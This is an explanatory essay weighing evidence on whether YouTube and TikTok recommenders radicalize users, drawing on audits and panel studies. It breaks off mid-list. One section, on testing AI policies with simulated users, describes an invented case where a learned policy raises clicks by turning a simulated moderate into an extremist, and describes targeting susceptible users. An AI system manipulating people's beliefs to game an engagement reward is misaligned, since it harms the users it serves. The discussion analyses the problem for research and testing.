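# Recommender "rabbit holes", rapid radicalization and how far simulated users should be allowed to change their minds

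## The rabbit-hole claim and the question it raises for tests with simulated users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos or posts, to show each user. On YouTube, it fills the homepage and the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) cites the company's marketing director, who told a committee of the British House of Commons that about 70% of what people watch on YouTube comes from recommendations. Since 2018, critics have said that such systems lead ordinary users step by step to extreme content and then to extreme views. Researchers who have tested this rabbit-hole claim disagree about how much of it is true. Their disagreement now also matters to people who build AI systems, because some of them test for manipulation by having a system interact with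 simulated people, and they have to decide how easily to let a simulated person become an extremist.

YouTube originally ranked videos by overall popularity. YouTube says its later system compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers, so a tennis fan may get jazz videos because other tennis fans watch jazz. The system uses clicks, likes, shares, surveys in which viewers give a video one to five stars, and watch time, which the company added in 2012 because a click does not show that anyone watched. Maximizing engagement means choosing videos to make some total of this behavior, such as clicks or minutes watched, as high as possible. That total does not measure how the viewing affects the viewer. The star ratings help a little, but someone who has come to believe that the Earth is flat may give five stars to flat-earth videos, which YouTube says it does not want to recommend.

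### Where the claim came from

*Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*, by O'Callaghan, Green and colleagues, used the phrase before the controversy began. The study started from YouTube channels that far-right Twitter accounts had linked to in 2012 and 2013. It found that a viewer who opened an extreme-right video was likely to get more extreme-right videos and unlikely to get anything else. This is a rabbit hole in the plain sense of a run of recommendations that narrows around one kind of content, though the content need not grow more extreme. The study does not show how an ordinary viewer would get there, since it started from channels that far-right accounts were already sharing.

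The stronger version reached a wide public on March 10, 2018, when the New York Times published *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, an essay by Zeynep Tufekci, a scholar of technology and society at the University of North Carolina. Tufekci (2018) described watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article and then being recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a new account, YouTube recommended left-leaning conspiracy videos. Videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In her account, Google sells more advertising when people watch for longer, and its software had apparently come to recommend content more extreme than what they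 came for because it kept them watching. She did not suppose that anyone at the company had planned this.

These were informal trials by one person, and Tufekci wrote that good data was hard to come by. *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018), published in Fortune the next day, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions a month earlier. That investigation, *How YouTube Drives People to the Internet's Darkest Corners* (Nicas, 2018), found that recommendations often presented divisive, misleading or false content.

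The early reports were less independent of one another than they may look. The Journal had help from Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on the recommender, and Tufekci cites both him and the Journal as her first signs of confirmation. The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) was based on Chaslot's own program, which picked a starting video through a word search and then recorded several layers of "Up Next" recommendations. The program had no viewing history, so it captured what the system offered to an unknown visitor rather than to a particular person after months of use.

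The claim spread all the same. In June 2019 the New York Times profiled Caleb Cain, a young man who, according to Social Media Today's summary, had been drawn into far-right conspiracy theories by YouTube's recommendations. Other articles blamed YouTube for Jair Bolsonaro's election in Brazil. After the 2019 Christchurch terror attack, 49 countries signed the Christchurch Call, a pledge that included a commitment to review algorithms that may drive users toward violent extremist content. People in extremist movements say similar things. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), an activist of the British far-right group Patriotic Alternative credits the algorithm with his radicalization and recalls YouTube playing a six-hour pro-Hitler film while he did his washing.

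### YouTube's 2019 changes

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and less misinformation that could harm people. Its examples were videos about miracle cures, a flat Earth and false claims about the September 11 attacks. YouTube said this material made up less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos stayed up, so people could still find them by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

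YouTube then published two figures for the result, which measure different things. In June, its post *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the watch time such content got from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70% after more than 30 changes, but only for "non-subscribed" recommendations, which exclude channels people already followed. This second figure compares four weeks in September and October with January. Neither post gives the hours behind its percentage. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, pointed out that nobody outside the company had checked either number against records of what people watched.

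Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) provided a partial outside check in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. (The second author is the same Chaslot.) They gathered 8 million "watch next" recommendations over 15 months, starting each day from the newest videos of more than a thousand news and information channels. A text classifier scored how likely each recommended video was to be a conspiracy video, and about 78% of those it flagged were. The share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to 3% around the start of June 2019. When weighted by the popularity of the video being watched, the share then rose again, and by February 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the first announcement. These findings don't refute YouTube's 70% figure, because the researchers counted recommendations shown to an anonymous visitor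 while the company counted minutes watched, and they used different lists of bad videos.

A change on a known date also gives researchers something close to an experiment. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, tracked links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit for eight months around the January announcement. Sharing of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending declined on both sites, while sharing of mainstream news rose. That suggests that recommendations had been supplying part of the audience. But sharing of other videos from conspiracy-oriented channels jumped on Reddit, which would be unexpected if recommendations alone drove sharing.

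In the later research, "YouTube's recommender" refers to at least two different systems, so data from 2018 and 2020 can differ without either being wrong.

### Three claims in one

Chen and colleagues complain that fears about rabbit holes rested on anecdotes and that the term had no precise definition. Part of the trouble is that the popular claim runs several statements together:

- The system recommends items more extreme than those the user started with.
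- The user watches them because the system recommended them, and would not have watched them otherwise.
- The user's beliefs move toward extremism as a result.

A radicalization pathway is a run of recommendations or viewing that moves toward more extreme content. Radicalization is a change in the person's beliefs. The first can happen without the second, as it did with Tufekci, who got the recommendations, looked at the videos and wrote a critical essay. Her trials are evidence only about what the system recommends. She also claims that the recommendations change people, comparing the system to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food until the customers' tastes adjust, but she doesn't measure anyone's tastes.

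Whether people watch *because* of a recommendation depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who already wants far-right videos may click on a recommended one, but might have searched for another if it hadn't appeared. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips similarly argue that the audience's demand, which older media left unmet, explains more than the algorithm does. The Patriotic Alternative activist can presumably remember which film came on during the washing, but he is much less able to know whether he would have found it, or something like it, another way.

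Evidence about beliefs has to come from measuring beliefs, and minutes watched are no substitute. A belief shift is a change in a stated belief between two points in time, and its size means little without the scale and the time span. Munger and Phillips liken the popular rabbit-hole theory to the discredited "hypodermic needle" model of mass communication, in which a message directly influences whoever receives it.

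It also matters how fast the change happens and in what share of users. Even a small share matters on a platform as large as YouTube, which had more than 1.5 billion users in 2018, by the Journal's count. If one user in 100,000 went through the full sequence, almost any survey would miss it, but it would still have happened to 15,000 people. Averages can also mislead. YouTube says that borderline content is not more engaging on average and satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. Both statements may well be true, but a personalized system can recommend that content to the particular viewers who find it appealing.

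### A simulated moderate turns extremist

Speed and share also matter for how developers test AI systems before release. A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which an AI system chooses what to show or say, such as the next list of videos or a chatbot's next reply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers should estimate how a policy would change users' preferences before they deploy it. Testing the policy on real people would risk the harm designers want to avoid, so they test it on simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people.

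In the paper's setup, a user's preferences at time *t* are a list of numbers, *u*, and each item is a list of the same length, *x*. The user's value from an item is the product *uᵀx*, which is large when the two lists match. The policy offers a slate of items based on the history so far. The simulated user picks one, its internal state changes according to a rule called the preference dynamics, and the policy offers the next slate. Developers often train such policies by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find the behavior that brings the most reward over the whole run. If the reward is engagement, a policy that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, has long warned about click-maximizing systems for this reason.

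In an invented example, a simulated moderate receives 100 recommendations and clicks on three of every ten mainstream videos and one of every ten extremist ones. A policy that recommends only mainstream videos gets 30 clicks. But the programmer has written the simulation so that after watching three extremist videos the user becomes an extremist, who clicks on eight of every ten extremist videos. A policy that recommends only extremist videos therefore gets three clicks from the first 30 recommendations and 56 from the remaining 70, for a total of 59. A policy that looked only one click ahead would never try this, because mainstream videos get more clicks at first, but one that learns from the whole run will probably find it.

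The test may have uncovered something about the policy or about the program that plays the user. If real people react in this way, the designers have found a manipulation incentive, meaning that the policy gets more reward by changing the user than by serving the user. If no real person does, the policy has found a simulator exploit, a behavior that gets reward only because the simulated user reacts as nobody would. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits a loophole in the reward, from a simulator bug, which lets the policy discover behavior that is impossible in reality. In the training record, though, both appear as an increase in clicks.

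Designers also can't assume that an error confined to a small part of the simulation will be harmless. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this as a general problem for any agent that optimizes against an imperfect learned model of reality, because the best policy for the model will exploit the model's inaccuracies. Training is in effect a search for those inaccuracies. A simulated user could react sensibly to nearly everything and still defeat the test's purpose through one odd reaction.

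One remedy is a plausibility filter, a rule that removes or limits simulated reactions that the designers judge impossible or too unlikely in people. They might cap how far one video can move a belief. But whoever sets the cap largely decides in advance whether the test will find manipulation. In the invented case, if conversion takes seven videos instead of three, the manipulative strategy brings in 31 clicks and still narrowly wins. If it takes eight, the strategy brings in 24 clicks and loses, so the incentive to manipulate disappears.

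The share of users who react this way matters too. A policy that treated everyone alike would gain 29 clicks on each user who converts after three videos and lose 20 on each user who never does, so the push would increase total clicks only if more than about two in five users converted. But policies use each user's history, and one that can identify susceptible users, those it could move much further than most people, can push only them. The push then increases total clicks even if only a tiny share of users are susceptible.

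Developers who mistake a fault in their simulation for a real effect raise a false alarm. They may penalize or scrap a harmless policy, or publish a finding about the persuasive power of AI that is an artifact of their own code. Carroll and colleagues knowingly accept some false alarms. Their method flags preference changes that stray from a set presumed safe, and they say it will penalize some harmless policies.

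The opposite mistake is to miss a danger. A filter based on how most people behave would remove susceptible simulated users first, because their reactions look like errors. The policy would then pass a test that included no such users, and go on to make recommendations to real ones after release.

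## Audits with automated accounts

An audit is a study that feeds a recommender controlled inputs and records what it recommends. Researchers use audits because companies like YouTube and TikTok keep their code and most of their data private. The inputs usually come from automated accounts called sock puppets, which *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes as scripts that use the platform as if they were people.

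A typical audit has four steps:

1. Seed the account. The researchers give it a history, for example by having it watch 100 conservative videos. The history needn't come from the platform itself. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), automated browsers visit news articles from one political camp, or articles containing misinformation, and then open YouTube's homepage.
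2. Let it click by a rule. The simplest rule is to accept whatever plays next. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, each script opened a random video, let autoplay pick the next four, and saved 20 recommendations at each step.
3. Label what the system recommends. Researchers do this by hand, look up the channel on a list, or ask a language model.
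4. Compare. The researchers check whether the recommendations change as the account goes on, or whether they differ from those of a control account that behaved differently in one respect.

Training the accounts, the first step, causes the most trouble. An account with no history gets the recommendations given to new users, while a trained account gets those given to someone with a particular viewing history. Training can also fail unnoticed. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that passively watching partisan videos did not meaningfully personalize the feed politically, so the researchers had the accounts search for partisan content as well. They then checked the feeds to see whether TikTok had picked up each account's leaning. Without that check, an auditor might report that TikTok doesn't steer partisans when it had simply not identified the accounts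 as partisan.

### Two audits of what a stranger sees

The best-known audit, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), sorted 349 channels into four groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" (85 channels) consists of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects like race and IQ. The alt-lite (112) flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them. The alt-right (84) openly promotes ideas like a white ethnostate, and the researchers used it to represent extreme content. The other 68 channels, from ordinary media outlets, serve as a comparison.

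"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" draws on about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations, which YouTube displayed on a channel's own page. The researchers collected them between May and July 2019 without logging in. They mapped which channels led to which, then simulated viewers who started on one channel and followed five recommendations at random, favoring the more frequent ones. With channel recommendations, about 4% of simulated viewers who started in the alt-lite reached an alt-right channel, as did 1.5% of those who started in the Intellectual Dark Web. With video recommendations, only about 0.05% of those who started in the alt-lite did. The paper therefore concludes that viewers could reach alt-right videos only through channel recommendations.

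Even the video figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the sample, and the simulated viewer was not allowed to follow those. The paper gives more weight to the channel results for this reason. But the popular claim is mostly about the "Up Next" panel, where the simulation found almost no route to the alt-right.

The same paper also analyzes real people, using 72 million comments by about 6 million users. The researchers followed people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos in a given period through later years. Of those from 2017 whom they could still track in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had commented on an alt-right video, most of them only once or twice. The rate was less than half as high among people who had commented only on the media channels. Of the people who commented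 on alt-right videos in 2018, roughly 40% had once commented only on the two milder groups, whereas the share who had once commented only on the media channels never exceeded 6%.

This is decent evidence that some people moved toward more extreme channels, but not that recommendations moved them, because a comment doesn't record how its writer found the video. The authors acknowledge that their work provides little insight into why people migrate. They also treat comments as a sign of agreement, which has some support, since only five of the 900 randomly chosen comments they read criticized the video. But commenters may not be typical viewers, as Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and about 10,000 comments.

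That last example comes from *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019), which reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. Ledwich and Zaitsev labeled 816 political channels and collected the recommendations that YouTube showed an anonymous visitor. To estimate how often viewers of channel A saw a recommendation for channel B, they multiplied A's views by the number of recommendations they counted per video (ten) and by the share of A's recommendations that went to B. Then they compared the estimates in each direction.

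On balance, recommendations led away from fringe channels and toward mainstream and partisan ones. An estimated 5.5 million more recommendations went from conspiracy channels to partisan right-wing channels, a category dominated by Fox News, than went the other way. White nationalist channels received almost no recommendations, and even the recommendations on their own videos mostly led to other kinds of channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

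Critics responded within days. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had spent a year studying the subject with students at Princeton, objected that the study included no users and no model of how a user behaves. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," Narayanan wrote, as Tubefilter (2019) reported. Kevin Roose, who had written the New York Times profile of Caleb Cain, said that a study would need personalized, logged-in data collected over time. Tufekci laughed at the idea of studying recommendations without logging in, according to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*.

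Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated the objection. They thought it would be odd for YouTube to use very different criteria for anonymous and logged-in viewers, and cited a paper by YouTube's engineers in support. But they also noticed that recommendations become more finely tuned with each video watched, which they list as a limitation and which somewhat weakens their argument. After publication, Zaitsev described the finding more modestly, saying that they were not really claiming that YouTube deradicalizes people, only that it is a leap to say that it radicalizes them.

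In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann rewrote the abstract so that the result applied only to new users with no viewing history. This seems to be the right correction. The narrower finding is useful because if YouTube had pushed everyone, including new users, toward fringe content in late 2019, this audit should have detected it.

The objection to audits without an account also applies to studies on the other side, including Chaslot's early program and the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who had acknowledged the problem before Tubefilter (2020) raised it. The critics overreached when they implied that such an audit can't find a rabbit hole, because recommendations still depend on the video that is playing, and a browser that keeps its cookies can build up a history without logging in.

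The two audits largely agree about what YouTube recommended, despite their different rhetoric. In Ribeiro and colleagues' data, about one in 800 video recommendations on alt-lite channels led to an alt-right channel, which is hard to distinguish from Ledwich and Zaitsev's "almost no traffic". Only Ribeiro and colleagues counted channel recommendations and followed commenters. Both audits came after YouTube had begun its 2019 changes.

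### 100,000 accounts with a viewing history

The next step was to give the accounts a history of activity. Whittaker and colleagues tested such accounts on three platforms and found that YouTube amplified extreme and fringe content after an account had interacted with far-right material, while Reddit and the lightly moderated network Gab did not. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues published the largest such audit in 2023, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*.

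The researchers used Twitter data to score each video's political slant. They found the people who had tweeted a link to the video and counted how many well-known figures on the left (*L*) and right (*R*) those people followed. The slant is (*R* − *L*)/(*R* + *L*), from −1 to +1. If the people who shared a video followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left, it would score +0.5. The researchers divided this scale into five bands, from very left to very right, and trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each one watch 100 videos from a single band for 30 seconds apiece. They then recorded each puppet's homepage. After that, each puppet opened a random video and followed the "Up Next" recommendations 20 steps deep. The puppets had no Google accounts, so YouTube had to recognize them by their cookies.

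The homepage recommendations reflected the training. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48%. For the puppets trained on centrist videos, more of the first recommendations were right or very right (about 44%) than moderate (30%).

Following the recommendations made much less difference to the slant. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched went from +0.77 to +0.79, and the very-left figure went from −0.75 to −0.79. The three groups in between showed no such progression. Although the very-right videos became only slightly more extreme, very-right puppets did get more of them. The share rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one step and was about 1.3 times that level after 20. Very-left puppets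 got no lasting increase in very-left videos.

But the slant measures who shares a video rather than what is in it. A Fox News clip and a white nationalist lecture could get the same score if the same sort of people tweeted them. Also, a group that starts at +0.77 has little room to rise. So the researchers also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had put into categories such as alt-right, conspiracy and QAnon. These "problematic" channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share fell somewhat.

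Although that figure is small, 36.1% of the puppets came across at least one such recommendation, ranging from 32% of the left and center puppets to 40% of the very-right puppets. The two results are compatible, because if each of 20 videos had an independent 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, a third of viewers would come across one. The differences by ideology were also modest. Very-right puppets got 22,146 recommendations for listed channels and center puppets got 16,101, out of roughly equal numbers of recommendations overall.

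Whether 2.5% is alarming depends on what is on the lists. They include the Intellectual Dark Web, religious conservatives and socialists as well as white nationalists. A recommendation for Joe Rogan's podcast could count as problematic, so the share for the kind of content that worried Tufekci must be smaller than 2.5%. But the lists are less complete at later steps. They covered about 38% of the channels that came up at the first step, counting the harmless ones, but only 22% at the twentieth, so Haroon and colleagues think they probably undercounted problematic recommendations.

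Manoel Ribeiro, the lead researcher on the 2019 audit, told Tech Policy Press in *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm* that the findings show following the rabbit hole does increase recommendations of extreme content. That is a fair description of the effect's direction, but the increase is one or two recommendations in a hundred for a viewer who accepts every suggestion, which real people don't do.

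### Short videos

On TikTok and YouTube Shorts, users swipe to get the next video, so watch time largely takes the place of clicks. Audits of these feeds have often found that they lead accounts away from politics.

Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, started from about 2,400 Shorts on the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election, plus a similar number on general subjects. A fresh browser with no history opened each one and scrolled through 50 recommendations, for a total of 685,842 videos. Relevance to the original political topic dropped to nearly zero at the first recommendation, and entertainment replaced it. Watching each video for three seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute made no real difference.

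The click rule may explain part of this. The browser spent the same amount of time on every video, whether political or about cats, so it gave YouTube no sign of a particular interest in Taiwan. The audit shows only that Shorts doesn't keep a new user on a political topic when that user shows no preference for it.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts with more definite interests. Each was assigned a topic (the flat Earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and usually one side of the issue. An account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos. It then scrolled through TikTok's "For You" feed for up to about an hour a day, usually for 15 days. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 used each video's title, description and transcript to classify whether it fit the account's interest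 and opinion. The account watched fitting videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. In tests on videos that the researchers had labeled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90%.

Most of the accounts had cooking as a second interest, and they watched and liked every cooking video they came across. In the 32 accounts that had searched for both subjects at the start, cooking videos almost completely replaced those on the other topic. Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, had searched only for the contested subject and took up cooking when it appeared in the feed. Over the whole period, the climate accounts in this group got six videos on climate change, the vaccine accounts 126 on vaccines, the flat-earth accounts 735 on the flat Earth, and the politics accounts 5,117 on US politics.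 Cooking overtook the flat Earth after about five days, but it never overtook politics, which settled at 60 to 80% of the politics accounts' feeds.

TikTok gave the politics accounts a rabbit hole in the sense of a narrow feed, made up mostly of videos from the side they had started on. The accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos saw only about two more vaccine videos on average, which is close to the opposite of what the rabbit-hole claim predicts. The flat-earth believers got a stream of flat-earth content for a while. The researchers suspect that TikTok suppresses some misinformation topics. They point out that vaccine hashtags are about as popular as political ones, so popularity alone can't explain the gap between the two topics.

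The rule the accounts followed matters here too. They watched recipes as readily as conspiracy theories, so a system designed to keep them watching could recommend recipes without reducing how much they watched. A person who cared only about vaccines might get a different feed. Pecher and colleagues also measured the videos' topics and which side they took, but not how extreme they were, so a politics account could have drifted from campaign speeches to calls for violence without these measurements detecting it.

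The TikTok audits also differ on political direction. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) describes 323 experiments in Texas, New York and Georgia between April and November 2024, with accounts that watched about 394,000 videos. Accounts seeded with Republican content got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their own party than Democratic ones did, and the Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing party. Pecher and colleagues found the opposite lean when they seeded four accounts with content from both sides of US politics. In January 2026, TikTok gave those accounts mostly left-leaning videos, increasingly so over time. Four accounts is a very small sample, but both results may be correct for their dates, since the US changed governments in between.

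### Running the same audit again

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits of what makes TikTok personalize a feed, to examine how long audits stay true. The work took about nine person-months. One of the original teams had published incomplete code, and the other team's link did not work. The original papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and one audit had relied on interest in a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement, and the company banned five of the new accounts during the audit and 15 afterward. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers gave up there.

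The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but more than three years later, watching a video for longer appeared to matter more. This finding is tentative because the changes behind it are tiny. The feeds of accounts that watched selectively became only one or two percentage points less similar to those of the control accounts. When the researchers measured the popularity of the recommended videos instead, the pattern was different.

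They also requested TikTok's own records of their accounts under European privacy law. The viewing history was nearly complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. An audit on the website may therefore be testing likes that the recommender never receives. This could affect Pecher and colleagues' results too, since they used the website, although their accounts also watched the matching videos in full. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a method for auditing the phone app, which most earlier TikTok audits had avoided.

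YouTube audits have been repeated less often. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) repeated part of an older misinformation audit in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* and generally did not find the improvement they had expected. The French election audit appeared in November 2026 but used data from 2022, so it describes the system as it was more than four years earlier.

When Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts that did exactly the same things at the same time, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average, down from 35% in the original audit. A difference between two accounts may therefore be due to chance. The tests that journalists were still running in 2026, like Tufekci's in 2018, are best treated as single trials. They can show that a path to some video exists, but not how many people would end up on it.

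### The account has no mind to change

A well-run audit can show what a recommender offered, at a certain time, to an account that clicked in a certain way. This is evidence about the first of the three statements in the popular claim, and for YouTube after 2019 the audits mostly count against the strong form of that statement. They provide little evidence about the second statement, that people watch because of the recommendations. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click, and that their results show what would happen if users followed the recommendations. Some newer audits start each account with a real person's viewing history, but still use a rule to choose what the account clicks after that.

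Audits can't test the third statement, about beliefs, because they hold the accounts' beliefs fixed by design. Pecher and colleagues instructed the language model to keep their flat-earth accounts' belief in a flat Earth the same from the first day to the last. In this respect, a sock puppet is a very simple simulated user whose preferences never change. Developers can learn something from these studies about how a real recommender reacts to a given pattern of clicks, but not about how many videos it takes to convert a moderate.

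## Studies that follow real users

A panel study follows the same real people over time. To test the rabbit-hole claim, researchers usually record participants' web browsing, either through a company that already tracks them for market research or through an extension they agree to install. Unlike sock puppets, the people in a panel choose what to watch, so these studies can provide some evidence on whether people watch extreme videos *because* YouTube recommends them. A few also include questions about participants' beliefs.

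The largest of these studies, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), uses records from the audience-measurement company Nielsen for 309,813 Americans who used YouTube on a desktop computer between January 2016 and December 2019. The records include 21 million visits to videos and everything else these people opened in the browser, but not what YouTube recommended.

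Chen and colleagues had far fewer participants, 1,181, but collected more information about each. Their browser extension ran between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days per person, and recorded each video visit and the recommendations beside the video. Most participants had also answered survey questions about women and race in 2018. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people with resentful views, then weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

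Both teams built their channel lists partly from the audits by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' "far right" category roughly matches Chen and colleagues' "extremist" category. The milder category, which Hosseinmardi's team calls "anti-woke" and Chen's team calls "alternative", covers hosts who attack progressive politics or discuss discredited ideas sympathetically. Joe Rogan alone accounts for more than a fifth of the time Chen's participants spent on alternative channels.

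### A small audience that watches a lot

In the 2020 data, 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. But 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative ones. In a sample of 1,181 people, 0.6% is about seven people, although the actual number may be different because the data are weighted.

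These heavy viewers watched a median of 16 hours of YouTube videos of all kinds a week, while the median participant watched about 12 minutes. Most of the others who came across an extremist channel watched very little of it. Those who didn't subscribe to any such channels spent an average of two or three seconds a week on them.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similarly small audience in the earlier period. For each month, they sorted everyone who had watched at least a minute of political videos into communities by what they mostly watched. The far-right community made up about 0.05% of the panel. That is still a lot of people in a country the size of the United States, where the researchers estimate that about 335,000 people watched some far-right content in an average month.

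The far-right community shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016, but its share of all time spent on YouTube rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. So a roughly constant number of people were watching more. A recommender that deepened existing habits would produce this pattern, and so would casual viewers leaving while committed ones stayed.

Chen and colleagues also had a measure of the viewers' earlier beliefs, a hostile sexism score from 2018. The score runs from 1 to 5 and is based on how far people agree with statements, for example that women who lose fairly to men usually complain of discrimination. The study's statistical model predicts about five seconds a week on extremist channels for a person with the lowest score and 51 minutes a week for a person with the highest.

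Because a few participants do most of the viewing, a simulation modeled on the typical participant would leave out nearly all the heavy viewers. But heavy viewers aren't necessarily susceptible, since many may have made up their minds before they started watching.

### How people reach the videos

Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at the page each person had open just before a far-right video to see how people reached these videos. The table compares far-right videos with videos from mainstream left-leaning channels, the most popular political category.

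| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Mainstream left videos |
|---|---|---|
| Site outside YouTube | 41% | 34% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 11% |
| Channel page | 7% | 3% |
| Search | 6% | 10% |
| Other | 2% | 2% |

The researchers conclude that people are roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere else as from a previous video. This somewhat understates the recommender's possible role, because the recommender also fills the homepage. Counting views that came from either the homepage or a previous video, recommendations could account for up to 44% of far-right views in the table. The share could be even higher, since the researchers warn that some recommended videos may look like arrivals from outside because people had several tabs open. But someone who goes from one video to another may have clicked on a link in the description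 rather than a recommendation.

Far-right videos depended on recommendations slightly less than mainstream videos did. If YouTube had been promoting far-right videos especially heavily, they should have depended on recommendations more.

Users' visits to other sites suggest that much of the audience was already looking for this material. When people reached a right-wing or far-right video from a news site, that site was itself right-wing or far-right about half the time, such as Fox News, Breitbart or Infowars. Members of YouTube's far-right community were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites.

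Chen and colleagues found much the same in 2020. Viewers reached extremist videos from outside YouTube about 47% of the time, compared with 41% for ordinary videos. About 9% of extremist video views followed a visit to an alternative social media site such as Gab or 4chan. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for about 85% of extremist video views.

Recommendations still matter for people who already watch extremist videos. When a participant had one open, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to extremist channels. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news or non-political videos. This fits the idea of a rabbit hole, but mostly for people who had found extremist videos on their own.

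### Drift within an evening and over months

If recommendations move people step by step toward the extreme, far-right videos should be more common near the end of long sessions, when the recommender has had more chances to influence what people watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos were spread almost evenly through sessions of at least 20 videos, with slightly more near the start. Political videos of every kind also made up a smaller share of longer sessions. Chen and colleagues found no upward trend in 2020 either.

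This is good evidence against rapid radicalization, in which someone starts with a news clip and is watching white nationalists later the same day. It is much weaker evidence about slow change, because about 80% of the sessions in the Nielsen data consisted of a single video, and YouTube also uses what people watched on earlier days to choose recommendations.

About 2% of the people in the anti-woke community in a given month were in the far-right community the next month. The figure was 4% for the mainstream right, 1% for the center and close to zero for the mainstream left. In the other direction, 6% of the far-right community moved to the anti-woke community.

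At 2% a month, more than a fifth of anti-woke viewers would move to the far-right community within a year if each ran that risk independently every month. The real share is probably well below that, because people who watch some of both will switch back and forth and be counted repeatedly. The far-right community also did not grow, so at least as many people must have left it as joined. Still, the monthly averages are consistent with a minority having moved to the far right and stayed.

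Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at what people watched after a binge. People who watched four far-right videos in one session went on to watch about 31 seconds more far-right content per day than otherwise similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people with a growing interest in the far right are more likely to binge. Even if the binge caused the whole difference, half a minute a day is a much smaller change than the three-video conversion in the invented example of the simulated moderate.

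### Counting rabbit-hole events

Chen and colleagues wrote their own definition of a rabbit-hole event, with four conditions, and counted how many participants met them at least once:

1. The person follows a recommendation to a video from an alternative or extremist channel. This happened to 7.3% of participants.
2. The recommended video belongs to a more extreme category than the one the person was watching, which leaves 5.4%.
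3. The person doesn't subscribe to the recommended channel, which leaves 4.7%.
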